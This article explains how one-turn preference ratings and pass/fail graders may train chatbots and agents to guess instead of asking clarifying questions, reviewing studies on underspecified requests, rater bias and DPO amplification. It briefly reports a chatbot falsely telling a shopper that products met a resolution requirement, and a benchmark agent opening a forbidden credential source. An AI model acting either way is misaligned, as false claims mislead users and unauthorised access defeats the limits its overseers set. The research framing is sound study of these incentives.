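# How single-turn preference ratings and pass/fail agent graders score clarifying questions

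## Incomplete requests and the ways a model can respond to them

People often give a language model less information than it needs to do what they want. Someone who asks a chatbot "Who is the highest paid football player?" may mean association football or American football. The model can pick one sport and answer, cover both, or ask which one the person means. If it can search the web or read the person's files, it can also look there for clues. Its usual response depends partly on training, in which developers score the model's output and adjust the model to score higher. Two common kinds of score, comparisons of single replies and automatic pass/fail checks, are based only on the model's own output. Some researchers suspect that models trained this way learn to answer confidently when a short question would serve the user better.

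### Five replies to one question

The football question comes from *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024), which includes replies from two leading models of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 assumed "football" meant soccer and named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Google's Gemini assumed it meant American football and named Joe Burrow, a quarterback in the National Football League (NFL).

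A direct answer like these is one of five main responses that Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, distinguish. For the football question they would look roughly like this:

| Response | Example | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "Cristiano Ronaldo." | Nothing, unless the model picked the wrong sport |
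| Hedge | "In association football, Cristiano Ronaldo; in the NFL, Joe Burrow." | To pick out the relevant half |
| Clarifying question | "Are you asking about American football or association football?" | A short reply, and a wait for the answer |
| Interrogation | Questions about the sport, the league, the year, men's or women's teams, and whether sponsorship counts | Five replies before any answer |
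| Refusal | "I cannot answer that." | To rephrase or look elsewhere |

Herlihy and colleagues set the line between clarifying and interrogating at three questions. They judge every response by how useful the final answer is and how much mental effort the user has to make, using the reply's length as a rough measure of effort. Their example is a person who asks whether an outfit suits tonight's event. A hedge has to cover dress codes, fabrics and colours, while a brief question about the clothes and the dress code soon leads to a usable answer. For the football question, the hedge is hard to beat because two names fit into one sentence. So an ambiguous request does not automatically call for a question, and a sensible score would rate the hedge higher in such cases.

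A question clarifies a request only if its answer would settle which reading the user intends. Zhang and colleagues contrast the question about the sport with one about the time period. A user who means American football truthfully answers "currently" to the second question, and after this extra turn the model still names Ronaldo, who plays a different sport.

### What a request can leave out

Herlihy and colleagues define underspecification as an information gap between the user's goal, θ, and the stated request, *q*. A request is underspecified when it does not determine the goal. Pr(θ | *q*), the probability of a goal given only the words of the request, is then spread over several goals in unknown proportions. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with three people who type the football question, two of whom mean association football. The probabilities in this group are two thirds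 and one third, so even an accurate answer about Ronaldo fails one person in three. The gap depends on the setting as well as the wording. The same question typed into an app for NFL statistics would leave little doubt about the user's goal.

People have ordinary reasons for leaving details out of a request. Conversation is efficient because listeners fill in what speakers skip, and Herlihy and colleagues suggest that users rely on chatbots to do the same. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search many documents and write a long report with citations. They point out that users of these systems may lack the domain knowledge to ask a precise question, or may not yet have a clear idea of what they need. In programming, according to *RealSWE* (2026), users may omit the behaviour they want from a program because they do not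 see why it matters, or because they have not worked it out themselves. If they have not worked it out, a clarifying question cannot recover a missing detail, but it may prompt them to decide.

The football question is ambiguous because its words support more than one reading. Other requests have a single reading but lack a fact needed to answer them. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) creates one such request, "What is the weather?", by deleting the city from "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" The kind of answer the user wants is clear, but the weather tool needs a location that the request does not supply.

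Writers do not agree on what to call these two cases. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reserves "underspecified" for requests that pose a clear problem but omit something necessary to solve it. This narrower usage is helpful because ambiguity is easier to notice than a missing fact. Both readings of an ambiguous request are in the text, but nothing there marks a missing fact, and a model can silently fill in a likely value. The definitions given by Herlihy and colleagues and by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, cover both cases. The wider sense suits a discussion of scoring because in either case the model must guess, hedge, ask or look for more information.

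Huang and colleagues also sort the gaps by whether they concern the goal, the context or the constraints. In one of their tasks, the full instruction asks for a precise count of the lines in a file. An ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" instead, and a version with missing information names the file without saying what to produce. Context includes details such as which of several data sources is authoritative. Constraints are rules about what the model may touch or must preserve, and they are the most troublesome to omit because a task can look complete without them.

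### How common incomplete requests are

Herlihy and colleagues randomly sampled 600 English queries of at least three words from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language-model classifier sorted them into three groups: queries that state every important factor, queries that omit only minor ones, and "critical" queries that are difficult to answer well without the missing facts. More than 23% were critical. One asked for places to park near 72nd Street, and another said that a friend barely talked to the user any more and the user did not know why. Many OpenAssistant users already had experience writing prompts, so the researchers guess that the share is higher among novices.

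*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports a newer and much higher figure. GPT-4o labelled 500 questions from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and marked more than 75% as underspecified. This does not show that users have become vaguer, because the sample contained only English questions of 15 to 100 characters, which leave little room for detail. GPT-4o also had only two labels, with no middle group for minor omissions. The scheme treats "Why do people lie?" as underspecified because the answer could be psychological, social or philosophical, though most people who ask that would presumably be content with a direct answer.

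Estimates from human judges vary too. NQ-Open is a set of questions that people typed into Google. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators for a later project, AmbigQA, found about 56% of NQ-Open's queries ambiguous. In the original answers, questions with several distinct answers made up about 10% of the training portion and 42% of the development portion, and some of those answers differed only in formatting. Some uncertainty about the user's goal nearly always remains, so any percentage depends on how much uncertainty the researchers accept before they call a request ambiguous. The 23% figure is the most useful of these for judging when a clarifying question is worth asking, because it is meant to count the requests where the missing information spoils the answer. However, it relies on a language model's labels and covers only one population of users.

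Wen and colleagues studied what people leave out of their queries. They collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers who used a deep research agent, and picked out the conversations in which the researcher reworded the query after seeing an answer. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query included something the first one lacked. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked scope (such as a period or population), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, with some lacking more than one. The study included only queries that users had chosen to revise, so it doesn't measure how often queries in general lack these details.

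*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 programming sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. A language model sorted the users by type. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to a stable goal and corrects details. The "vague requester", who underspecifies the task and leaves the decisions to the AI, was less common. A nitpicker's opening request may still have been incomplete, since some of the corrections in the data supply information that the user had not given before.

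### Agents, and looking for the answer

The developers in those sessions were working with agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by reading files, running commands or calling a website, and continues step by step until it stops or someone stops it. In a typical session that Baumann and colleagues recorded, the agent reads and searches the code before it starts to edit. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the text the model works from, offers it tools and carries out the actions it proposes. (An "evaluation harness" is different software that runs a test and records the results.) Huang and colleagues treat the decision to ask or proceed as a product of both the model and the harness.

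Agents often cannot hedge. A chatbot can name two footballers in answer to an ambiguous question, but an agent that has to return a shirt to a shop cannot sensibly return two to be safe. However, an agent can look for the missing detail itself, which a plain chatbot cannot do. It may be able to infer the intended behaviour in an unclear bug report from the surrounding code, or it might find the city for a weather request in the user's calendar.

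An agent can find a missing detail by looking only if the environment contains it. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks in simulated shopping, music and other everyday apps, describes each task by its instruction, the starting state of the environment, the evaluation, and a set *K* of facts that only the user holds. If *K* is empty, the instruction and the environment together contain everything necessary, and the agent can in principle finish alone. In one example, a user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week". The agent can discover from the order history that the user bought several shirts that week, but nothing there shows which one the user means, so it has to ask.

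Gathering information means looking for the missing detail in files, tools or web pages that the agent may use for the task. Acquiring access means using or obtaining data, credentials or permissions beyond what the task gave. For example, an agent in one of Huang and colleagues' tasks opens a credential source that the rules forbid.

An agent may also message its user to report an obstacle or ask for approval. In the shirt example, it may have to report that the replacement size is out of stock, or it may need approval to buy if the price has gone up. An agent asking for approval knows what the user asked for and has already identified an action, but needs to know whether to go ahead. Studies do not always separate approval requests from clarifying questions. Huang and colleagues count any explicit request for information or permission as "clarification", so their rates cover more than clarifying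 questions in the strict sense.

A model can also express doubt without asking a question. A reply that begins "I assume you mean association football" gives the user some useful warning of the other reading, but the model has still acted on one reading without checking it. Wen and colleagues found that many deep research agents similarly went ahead without asking, even when they recognised that a query lacked something important.

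### Two kinds of training score

Chatbots learn much of their conversational manner from human comparisons of replies. An annotator reads a conversation up to the user's latest message and ranks two or more candidate replies. Developers use many such rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher numerical scores to the replies that people prefer. The language model then writes replies to many requests, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards replies that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings, but the human judgements can be the same.

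Zhang and colleagues describe a standard set-up in which annotators rank only the next reply. If one candidate is a clarifying question, the annotators do not see how the user would have answered it or how the model would have used the answer. Herlihy and colleagues argue that this produces models that favour the immediate turn over the whole conversation.

Agents can also learn from tasks that a program checks. The agent receives an instruction and an environment, and acts until it finishes or runs out of time. A grader then inspects the result and returns pass or fail. In engineering guidance from January 2026, the AI company Anthropic distinguishes an agent's closing message from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a seat, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For code, the grader usually runs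 a set of tests. Reinforcement learning on these results makes the actions in passing runs more likely and those in failing runs less likely.

Many of these environments have no user. *RealSWE* follows the format of SWE-bench, a widely used collection of programming tasks. The agent receives one description of the task and works to the end without further interaction. To let the agent ask questions, developers can add a simulated user, a program that knows the intended task and replies to the agent. Chen and colleagues built theirs from a language model and wrote the set *K* for each task as a list of questions with their answers. When the agent asks something, the simulated user checks whether the list covers it. If it does, the simulated user gives the answer in natural wording. Otherwise, it declines to answer, as a busy person might, with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself".

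## Why comparing single replies can undervalue a question

A person asks a chatbot who the highest paid football player is. One reply names Cristiano Ronaldo, and another asks which sport the person means. A rater has to choose between them before the person has answered. In 2024, two research groups separately suggested that choices like this teach chatbots to guess.

### The argument, premise by premise

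The argument has four steps:

1. The rater sees a request and some candidate replies, and nothing of what would follow.
2. A clarifying question is useful because of the better reply it makes possible one turn later.
3. A confident answer looks complete to a rater who reads the request in the same way.
4. The rater therefore tends to prefer the answer, and the resulting label teaches the model to answer.

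Developers usually have raters compare single replies. Herlihy and colleagues argue that raters therefore seldom see conversations in which a chatbot asks a question, because these take more than one turn. They also suspect that training data contains too many simple, well-specified requests that need no clarification. A model cannot learn to ask from comparisons in which no candidate reply is a question.

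A clarifying question by itself gives the user almost nothing. The person who asked about football still does not have the name they wanted, and the rater cannot see whether the next turn would provide the right one.

An answer can look more complete than it is. In one example from Herlihy and colleagues, a user writes, "Please give me a prompt for stable diffusion to generate a good-looking image." Stable Diffusion is a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. GPT-4's default reply described particles spreading evenly through a medium, with a colour gradient to bring out their movement. A rater who had never heard of the program might find this reply polished and complete. When the researchers told GPT-4 to clarify, it asked about the type of image, the colours and the themes. The same rater might think it had not started the task.

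Herlihy and colleagues write that raters may find an attempted answer more helpful than a clarifying question, even when the answer is wrong or wordy. Zhang and colleagues expect a similar bias towards "complete but presumptuous answers".

### Two objectives

Herlihy and colleagues describe the problem as a difference between two objectives. An objective is the quantity that training is meant to maximize.

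| | Whole conversation | Next reply only |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that results | π\* | π^RLHF |
| Quantity it maximises | E[*U*(θ, *q*, [*a*, *o*]\*, *a*)] | E[*U*(θ, *q*, *a*)] |
| Source of goals and requests | The chatbot's users | The annotators ("lab") |

A policy, π, is a rule that turns the conversation so far into the next reply. π\* is the best policy for users, and π^RLHF is the policy that RLHF is meant to produce. As before, θ is the user's goal and *q* is the request. *a* is the chatbot's reply, and *o* is what the user writes back. [*a*, *o*]\* stands for zero or more of these exchanges. *U* is utility, a number that measures how well the conversation serves the goal. E is the average over goals, requests and the policy's replies.

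The formula for the next reply contains no *o*, so nothing the user says later can add to the total. The formula simplifies real training by using *U* where real training uses a reward model's score.

Herlihy and colleagues find two faults in this objective. The first is that annotators differ from users. The same words may suggest different goals to the two groups (Pr_lab(θ | *q*) ≠ Pr(θ | *q*)), and even when the groups agree about the goal, they may value replies differently. Herlihy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that annotators prefer longer and more detailed replies than users do. A long reply is little trouble for an annotator, while a user has to find the useful part. Annotators may also give the ratings they believe the developer expects.

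The other fault is the horizon of a single turn, which rewards a larger gain now over a better conversation later.

Fixing either fault leaves the other in place. Annotators recruited from among the chatbot's own users would still be judging a single reply. Outside annotators who were shown the entire conversation might still take "football" to mean a different sport from the one most users have in mind.

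The one-turn objective can still reward some replies that acknowledge uncertainty. For example, a hedge that names both footballers provides all its value in that one turn. Herlihy and colleagues therefore expect RLHF to encourage hedges as well as direct answers.

### A request with two readings

Suppose that 60% of the people who type a request mean A and 40% mean B, and that a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Answering A straight away scores 0.6 on average. Asking which they mean and then answering correctly scores 1 − *k*, where *k* is the penalty for the extra turn. Asking is therefore better whenever *k* is below 0.4, which means that users mind the extra turn less than 40% as much as getting a wrong answer.

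Suppose raters split in the same proportions and each judges from their own reading. The 60% who read the request as A see a correct, finished answer next to a question and prefer the answer. The other 40% see a wrong answer and prefer the question. The majority vote labels the answer as better, and that label is wrong whenever *k* is below 0.4.

The vote picks the worse reply because it counts raters and ignores how much each one gains or loses. If *k* is 0.1, choosing the question means each A rater loses 0.1 and each B rater gains 0.9. The average gain from asking, across the whole group, is 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier projects that gathered several judgements per comparison combined them by majority choice.

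The question would still lose if every individual label were kept. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) describe the standard assumption that the probability of a rater preferring one reply to another is a logistic function of the gap between the replies' scores. This function is an S-shaped curve that turns any gap into a number between 0 and 1. If 60% of the labels favour the answer, the best-fitting reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot that only maximised this score would answer A every time, even though 40% of the labels favoured the question.

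The raters in this example divide exactly as users do, so the error doesn't come from a mismatch between the two groups. But a mismatch can also cause the error without a short horizon. Suppose 95% of raters read the request as A, and the developer shows them the whole conversation and averages their satisfaction instead of taking a vote. The answer then scores 0.95, while the question scores 0.9 if *k* is 0.1. The developer would train the chatbot to give an answer that is worth only 0.6 to its real users.

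### A request with five readings

A clarifying question should be more valuable when a request has more possible readings, but more readings also make it harder to argue that comparing single replies undervalues the question. If a request has five equally likely readings, an answer to one of them suits 20% of raters. The other 80% see an answer to something they did not have in mind, so they prefer the question. The majority label is then correct for any *k* below 0.8, and comparing single replies would teach the model to ask.

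Under the formula for the next reply, a question has a utility of zero because it contains no answer, while a guess has a utility of 0.2. A question does better in comparisons because a rater can prefer it to a plainly wrong answer.

The argument explains a penalty in this case only if raters also adopt whichever interpretation of the request the answer presents. They might do so because they often judge requests that somebody else wrote, and Herlihy and colleagues doubt that raters can reliably infer what the writer wanted. A rater might have no interpretation in mind until they read a fluent answer based on one.

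Let *s* be the share of the remaining 80% who go along with the answer in this way. The answer's support is then 0.2 + 0.8*s*, which is a majority once *s* exceeds 0.375. Adding more possible readings of the request raises this threshold, but never above one half. So if more than half of the raters who would otherwise have favoured another reading accept the answer's, the answer wins however ambiguous the request is.

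The premise that raters adopt an answer's reading of a request is more plausible for some requests than for others. A list of popular films in reply to "recommend a film" hardly looks like a guess, but a forecast for Pittsburgh in reply to "What is the weather?" shows the rater which city the model has assumed. The competing reply also matters, because a question that mentions both kinds of football reminds the rater of a reading that the answer about Ronaldo leaves out. Neither Herlihy and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how many raters adopt an answer's reading.

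### How GPT-4 responded in 2024

Herlihy and colleagues did test how a chatbot behaves, using GPT-4, which was state of the art when they wrote and is now several generations old. They tested it on the sample of 600 OpenAssistant queries and on synthetic requests for films, gifts and house plants. Each synthetic user had up to four requirements, which for films were genre, release period, audience and running time. A request that revealed at most one requirement counted as critically underspecified.

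GPT-4 replied under its default settings, and a language-model classifier sorted the replies by type. GPT-4 hedged and asked clarifying questions more often as requests became vaguer, but direct answers were the most common type by a wide margin at every level of missing detail, in both sets of requests.

These results rely on two classifiers. The reply classifier agreed with human labels on 81% of 280 replies and identified 29 of the 31 that people had marked as clarifying. The query classifier did much worse, identifying only 28 of 202 synthetic requests designed to be critically underspecified.

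Part of that gap may come from how the synthetic queries were built. A request for a film from the 1990s counts as critical under the synthetic rule, though many people would be happy with a few suggestions. The researchers knew what they had left out of the synthetic queries, so those results do not depend on this classifier. The labels on the OpenAssistant queries do, and so does the estimate that more than 23% of those queries were critical.

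#### The two-step film task

The researchers then measured what different first replies led to. If GPT-4 recommended films immediately, the conversation ended. A program calculated the fraction of the four requirements each film met and averaged it across the films in the reply. If GPT-4 asked a question, a simulated user revealed the requirements GPT-4 had asked about, and GPT-4 recommended films in the second turn. To get enough replies of each type, the researchers also instructed GPT-4 to ask about up to three factors in some runs and to hedge in others.

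After one turn, direct answers scored higher than hedges, and clarifying questions scored zero because they recommended no films. After the second turn, conversations that began with a clarifying question did much better, especially when the original request was critically underspecified. The measured value of a first reply therefore depends heavily on when the conversation is scored. But a program did the scoring, so the result is not evidence of how human raters would choose.

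Questions also did well on length, which the study used to measure mental effort. They were the shortest type of reply on average, however detailed the request was. Direct answers to the vaguest requests were the longest, because GPT-4 added explanations and extended lists. The measure leaves out the user's effort in answering the question and reading the model's second message.

The utility score probably penalises hedged replies too much. If a reply suggests one film for adults and another for children, a user could easily pick the suitable one, but averaging over both films still lowers the reply's score.

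#### Instructions to ask

Similar instructions had very different effects on GPT-4. When it was told to ask itself whether it had enough information for a good answer and to respond accordingly, its mix of replies stayed close to the default. It asked when requests were vague and answered when they were complete only after being told to ask the user about important missing factors, and to respond directly if nothing important was missing.

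On critically underspecified requests, using the second version for the first reply and the default settings afterwards gave the best results. The advantage shrank as requests became more complete. However, on the vaguest requests this instruction tended to produce interrogations, which Herlihy and colleagues consider irrational for a user to engage with, yet the simulated user never gave up. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed users are willing and able to answer, and that real users vary in both willingness and ability.

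They also point out a bias in the opposite direction, which may make the experiment understate what questions can achieve. GPT-4 often asked for finer detail about a requirement the user had already stated. A real person could often have supplied that detail, but the simulated user had nothing to add.

Another method chose an instruction for each request. It found the five most similar earlier requests, averaged the final scores that followed each type of first reply, and gave GPT-4 the instruction for the type with the highest average. This did better than the default, most clearly on the vaguest requests, and slightly better than the fixed instruction. It works because it scores first replies by the outcome of the conversation.

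GPT-4 could therefore ask useful questions when told to, but usually did not otherwise. This is consistent with the argument about annotation but does not confirm it, because the researchers did not compare GPT-4 before and after preference training, and no annotators rated its replies. Herlihy and colleagues call the link to annotation a conjecture in their abstract, but present it as the explanation in their conclusion. Zhang and colleagues say they "speculate" about this link.

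### Whether raters can look ahead

The argument assumes that raters judge a reply only by what it already contains. But a rater who sees a sensible question can imagine the user answering it and the model then replying well, and may therefore prefer the question after seeing just one turn.

Knox and colleagues make this idea precise. They suppose that people prefer the option with less regret, meaning the one that gives up less of the best result still available. They illustrate this with two short routes across a grid. Both take two steps, but one follows the best path while the other leaves the traveller four steps worse off. Someone who counts only the steps taken so far would rate the routes equally, but Knox and colleagues expect people to choose the first. A clarifying question is like a step on that route, since it delivers nothing yet but brings the user closer to the goal.

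The regret of an action *a* in a situation *s* is *V*\*(*s*) − *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), where *V*\*(*s*) is the best total value available from that situation and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking the action and acting optimally afterward. In the example with two readings and *k* at 0.1, the best policy asks, so *V*\* is 0.9. Asking has a regret of zero and answering A has a regret of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so a rater who judges by regret prefers the question.

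If raters judge replies by regret, a reward model's scores approximate the negative of regret, which Knox and colleagues call the optimal advantage. A chatbot that picks the highest-scoring reply at every turn then does the best thing for the whole conversation. Knox and colleagues note that RLHF for chatbots usually treats each reply as a separate choice and gives later rewards a weight of zero. This is short-sighted if scores reflect only immediate value, but harmless if they already include the value of later turns. Whether comparing single replies creates a bias against questions therefore depends on whether raters account for the rest of the conversation.

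Judging by regret is hard for a rater. To get the figure of 0.3, the rater has to set aside their own reading and consider the request from the chatbot's position, with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. A rater who takes the request to mean A will find that answering has no regret and asking has a regret of 0.1. This rater will prefer the answer even if they know exactly how the conversation would go.

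Knox and colleagues report that in their earlier work, regret described human preferences better than immediate reward did. The experiments in their 2023 paper used small grid worlds and preferences generated by a program. An annotator has to guess the goal behind a stranger's request, unlike a person looking at a map, who can see the destination.

Regret is also calculated as if everything after the question goes well. A rater who judges this way will overrate a question from a chatbot that ignores the user's answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) divides regret into a local part and a long-horizon part. The local part favours replies that the best policy would be more likely to give. It matches the objective of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train directly on rankings. The long-horizon part penalises later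 departures from the best policy. On this analysis, DPO implicitly assumes that the preferences come from conversations produced by the model in training. This matters for clarifying questions because their value depends on which model handles the user's answer.

A reply can also distort the rater's forecast. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. One chatbot, trained on judgements made immediately after the conversation, told a shopper who required 8K resolution that two products had it, when none of the options did. They compared this with training on judgements made after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. A language model stood in for the human judges in both kinds of training.

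The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the two kinds of chatbot. Participants immediately rated the service out of five. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again.

| Training | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Judgements after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

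Participants' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, even though one gave much worse advice. Annotators usually choose at this early point, knowing only what the reply has told them. The participants in this study had fixed requirements and were judging product advice, so their ratings do not show how people judge clarifying questions. But Liang and colleagues provide evidence that a confident reply can mislead people about what will follow, which makes it more plausible that an answer could also lead raters to accept its interpretation of a request. Zhang and colleagues propose letting raters answer the question and see the model's next reply before they choose, so that they don't have to predict it.

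## What preference data and preference training show about questions

If comparing single replies discourages clarifying questions, raters shown an ambiguous request should tend to prefer a reply that guesses what the user meant over one that asks. There is little direct evidence on this. Most of it comes from researchers looking for patterns in labels that developers had collected for other purposes. The few controlled comparisons are small, and some use a language model as the judge. The evidence on training is more detailed but comes mainly from one study.

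### What raters have chosen

The nearest thing to a win rate for questions comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built in 2022. Crowdworkers talked to language models and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and less harmful of two replies. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched this dataset and six others for features that were associated with the winning reply.

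The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find recurring features that distinguish one reply from another, rather than choosing the features in advance. It described the difference between two replies using an average of four features out of a possible 32. One language model named each feature from five examples, and another checked the name by applying it to new pairs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, with the difference in length held constant.

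In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions occurred in 24% of the data and was associated with a win rate 7 percentage points higher. That effect is modest for these datasets. Replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected lost 14 points against direct answers in HH-RLHF, and refusals lost 31 points on LMArena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models.

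The 7 points cover all kinds of requests, including those that needed no clarification, where raters had good reason to prefer the advice. Movva and colleagues also warn that a feature may accompany raters' choices without causing them, although a model can learn from the correlation either way. The abstract of *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* lists a dislike of "uncertainty or follow-up questions" among the patterns in six datasets. This is weak confirmation, because the paper applies the same technique to similarly popular datasets.

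However, voters seem to favour clarification when a request is unclear. For *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took conversations from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, and had GPT-4-Turbo rate the replies on 29 properties. GPT-4-Turbo classed 459 of the requests as having unclear intent. On these, "clarify intent" was among the three properties voters most favoured, along with relevance and freedom from severe errors. A reply can clarify intent by spelling out the possible readings without asking anything, so this result doesn't show how often questions win votes either. Admitting limits was among the properties voters liked least on the same requests, so they were not simply favouring doubt.

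Both findings could be true. Raters may dislike needless questions and value necessary ones. In that case the labels reflect the right preference, but a reward model can learn it only by distinguishing requests that need a question from those that don't. If it learns to penalize questions in general, it will also give lower scores to questions that raters would have welcomed.

### Questions against hedges

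The alternative to a clarifying question is often an answer that covers several readings, rather than a guess at one. In one small experiment, people preferred the question. For each of 100 ambiguous factual questions in *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), three annotators compared receiving a list of answers to every reading with answering a clarifying question and then receiving the one answer that fitted. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33, and the other 8 had no majority. All three annotators chose the clarifying question in 23 cases and the list in 5. Those 5 cases all involved questions with no more than three readings, which makes sense because a short list is easy to read.

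A language model ranked the two in the opposite order. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), whose first author also led the study with the football example, had the model score replies to underspecified prompts out of ten. Replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48, and clarifying questions averaged 6.94.

The annotators in the first experiment knew that a fitting answer would follow the question, while the language model scored the question alone. A bias caused by the short horizon would produce this reversal. But the two studies also used different prompts, replies and kinds of judge, so the horizon may not be the reason. A cleaner test would show the same people the same replies, with and without the next turn.

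*Diverging Preferences* also includes a few comparisons in which one model asked for clarification instead of answering directly. They come from WildBench, a test that uses real user requests and a language-model judge. Among the 50 prompts that seemed most likely to divide people, the researchers found six underspecified ones where a model had asked for clarification. The judge ranked the model that asked as the loser in five of the six. Six hand-picked cases cannot establish a rate, but the result is in the direction the argument predicts.

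Developers use language models to label preference data, so how these models judge questions matters for training as well as testing. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets, and GPT-4 did the ranking in two of them. A judge that undervalues questions can therefore pass that bias to models trained on its labels, even if no human rater shares it.

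### Length and labelling rules

Clarifying questions are usually short, and raters tend to favour long replies. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 29,347 replies that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among replies to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average. Length had a stronger association with ratings than any other textual feature they measured. In later turns, where people compared two replies from the same model, the difference was 1.84 points. The study did not measure questions, but the median reply had 57 words, and a question about which sport someone means has about ten. A reward model that learned to favour length would score the question lower even if no rater minded being asked.

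Reply length doesn't fully explain raters' preferences. Hauptvogel and colleagues found that the preferred reply was longer on average in all four of their datasets, but a rule based on length matched the raters' choice in only 52% of the HH-RLHF pairs it applied to, compared with 70% in the smaller MT-Bench dataset. The preference for direct advice in HH-RLHF also remained after Movva and colleagues controlled for length.

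Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told annotators to penalise unnecessary wordiness and to choose the shorter reply if two were otherwise tied, which would help a question only in a tie. The guidelines also ranked replies that follow all the instructions above those that do not. Given an unclear request, an annotator who applied this rule literally might choose a guess over a question, since a question has not yet done what the user asked. Another might prefer the question, reasoning that nobody can follow an instruction before knowing what it means. Developers could settle such cases in the guidelines, without adding a second turn to the comparison.

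### How a narrow preference becomes a habit

Training can amplify a small majority against questions until the model almost never asks them. The majority would matter little if the model only reproduced it.

The S-shaped curve that converts a gap in scores into a probability of preference is called the Bradley–Terry model. Its formula is

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the replies' scores. If a fraction *p* of the labels favours the answer over the question, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For the earlier 60/40 split, this is about 0.41.

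DPO applies the same formula directly to the chatbot's probabilities, with a setting, β, that controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. A smaller β allows a larger shift. At the optimum, the odds of answering rather than asking are the starting odds multiplied by (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β). In the football study, Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises *p*/(1 − *p*) to the tenth power.

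Suppose a chatbot has only these two replies available and starts by asking half the time. The formula gives these results:

| Labels favouring the answer | Score gap | Rate of asking if β = 1 | Rate of asking if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.5% | 0.14 | 46.5% | 20% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 40% | 1.7% |

The first row roughly matches the HH-RLHF result, if the 7 points are the difference between 53.5% and 46.5%. With β at 1, the chatbot asks as often as raters favour questions. With β at 0.1, a barely visible preference in the labels cuts how often it asks from 50% to 20%, and a 60/40 split almost eliminates questions. If developers replace the split with a majority vote, every label favours the answer and the formula has no finite optimum, so more training always pushes the chatbot further from asking.

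Real training usually stops before reaching the optimum, and the labels for one request affect the scores for others. *Diverging Preferences* tested how well reward models represent a split vote in practice, using two datasets in which at least three people had judged each pair. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting trivial disagreements. The researchers examined a sample by hand and found that underspecified requests contributed to about a fifth of these disagreements, because the two replies took different valid readings of the request.

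A well-fitted reward model should give a smaller score gap when people disagree, but the Bradley–Terry models in this study did not. Using the size of the gap to detect disputed pairs scored 0.44 to 0.49, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not help. A reward model that predicted a spread of scores for each reply scored 0.58 to 0.65, depending on the version and dataset. So the gap of 0.41 describes an ideal fit, and an actual reward model may give as large a gap when the preference for the guess is disputed as when it is unanimous.

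### Labels that include the next turn

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training improves when the label depends on what happens after a question. They used Llama 2 and Gemma, each with 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3, with 8 billion. All three were small base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The researchers first used examples written by GPT-4 to fine-tune each model to respond to factual queries with a clarifying question.

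Each model then produced six candidate questions per query, and the researchers ranked them to create training pairs for DPO. They compared two main ways of ranking. In the single-turn method, Starling, an existing reward model trained on over 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, scored the questions as written.

The double-turn method simulated the rest of the conversation:

1. Each accepted answer to the query stands for one user who wants that answer.
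2. A simulated user reads the clarifying question and replies in line with the answer they want.
3. A separate model reads the exchange and gives a final answer.
4. The question's score is the share of users whose final answer exactly matches the one they wanted.

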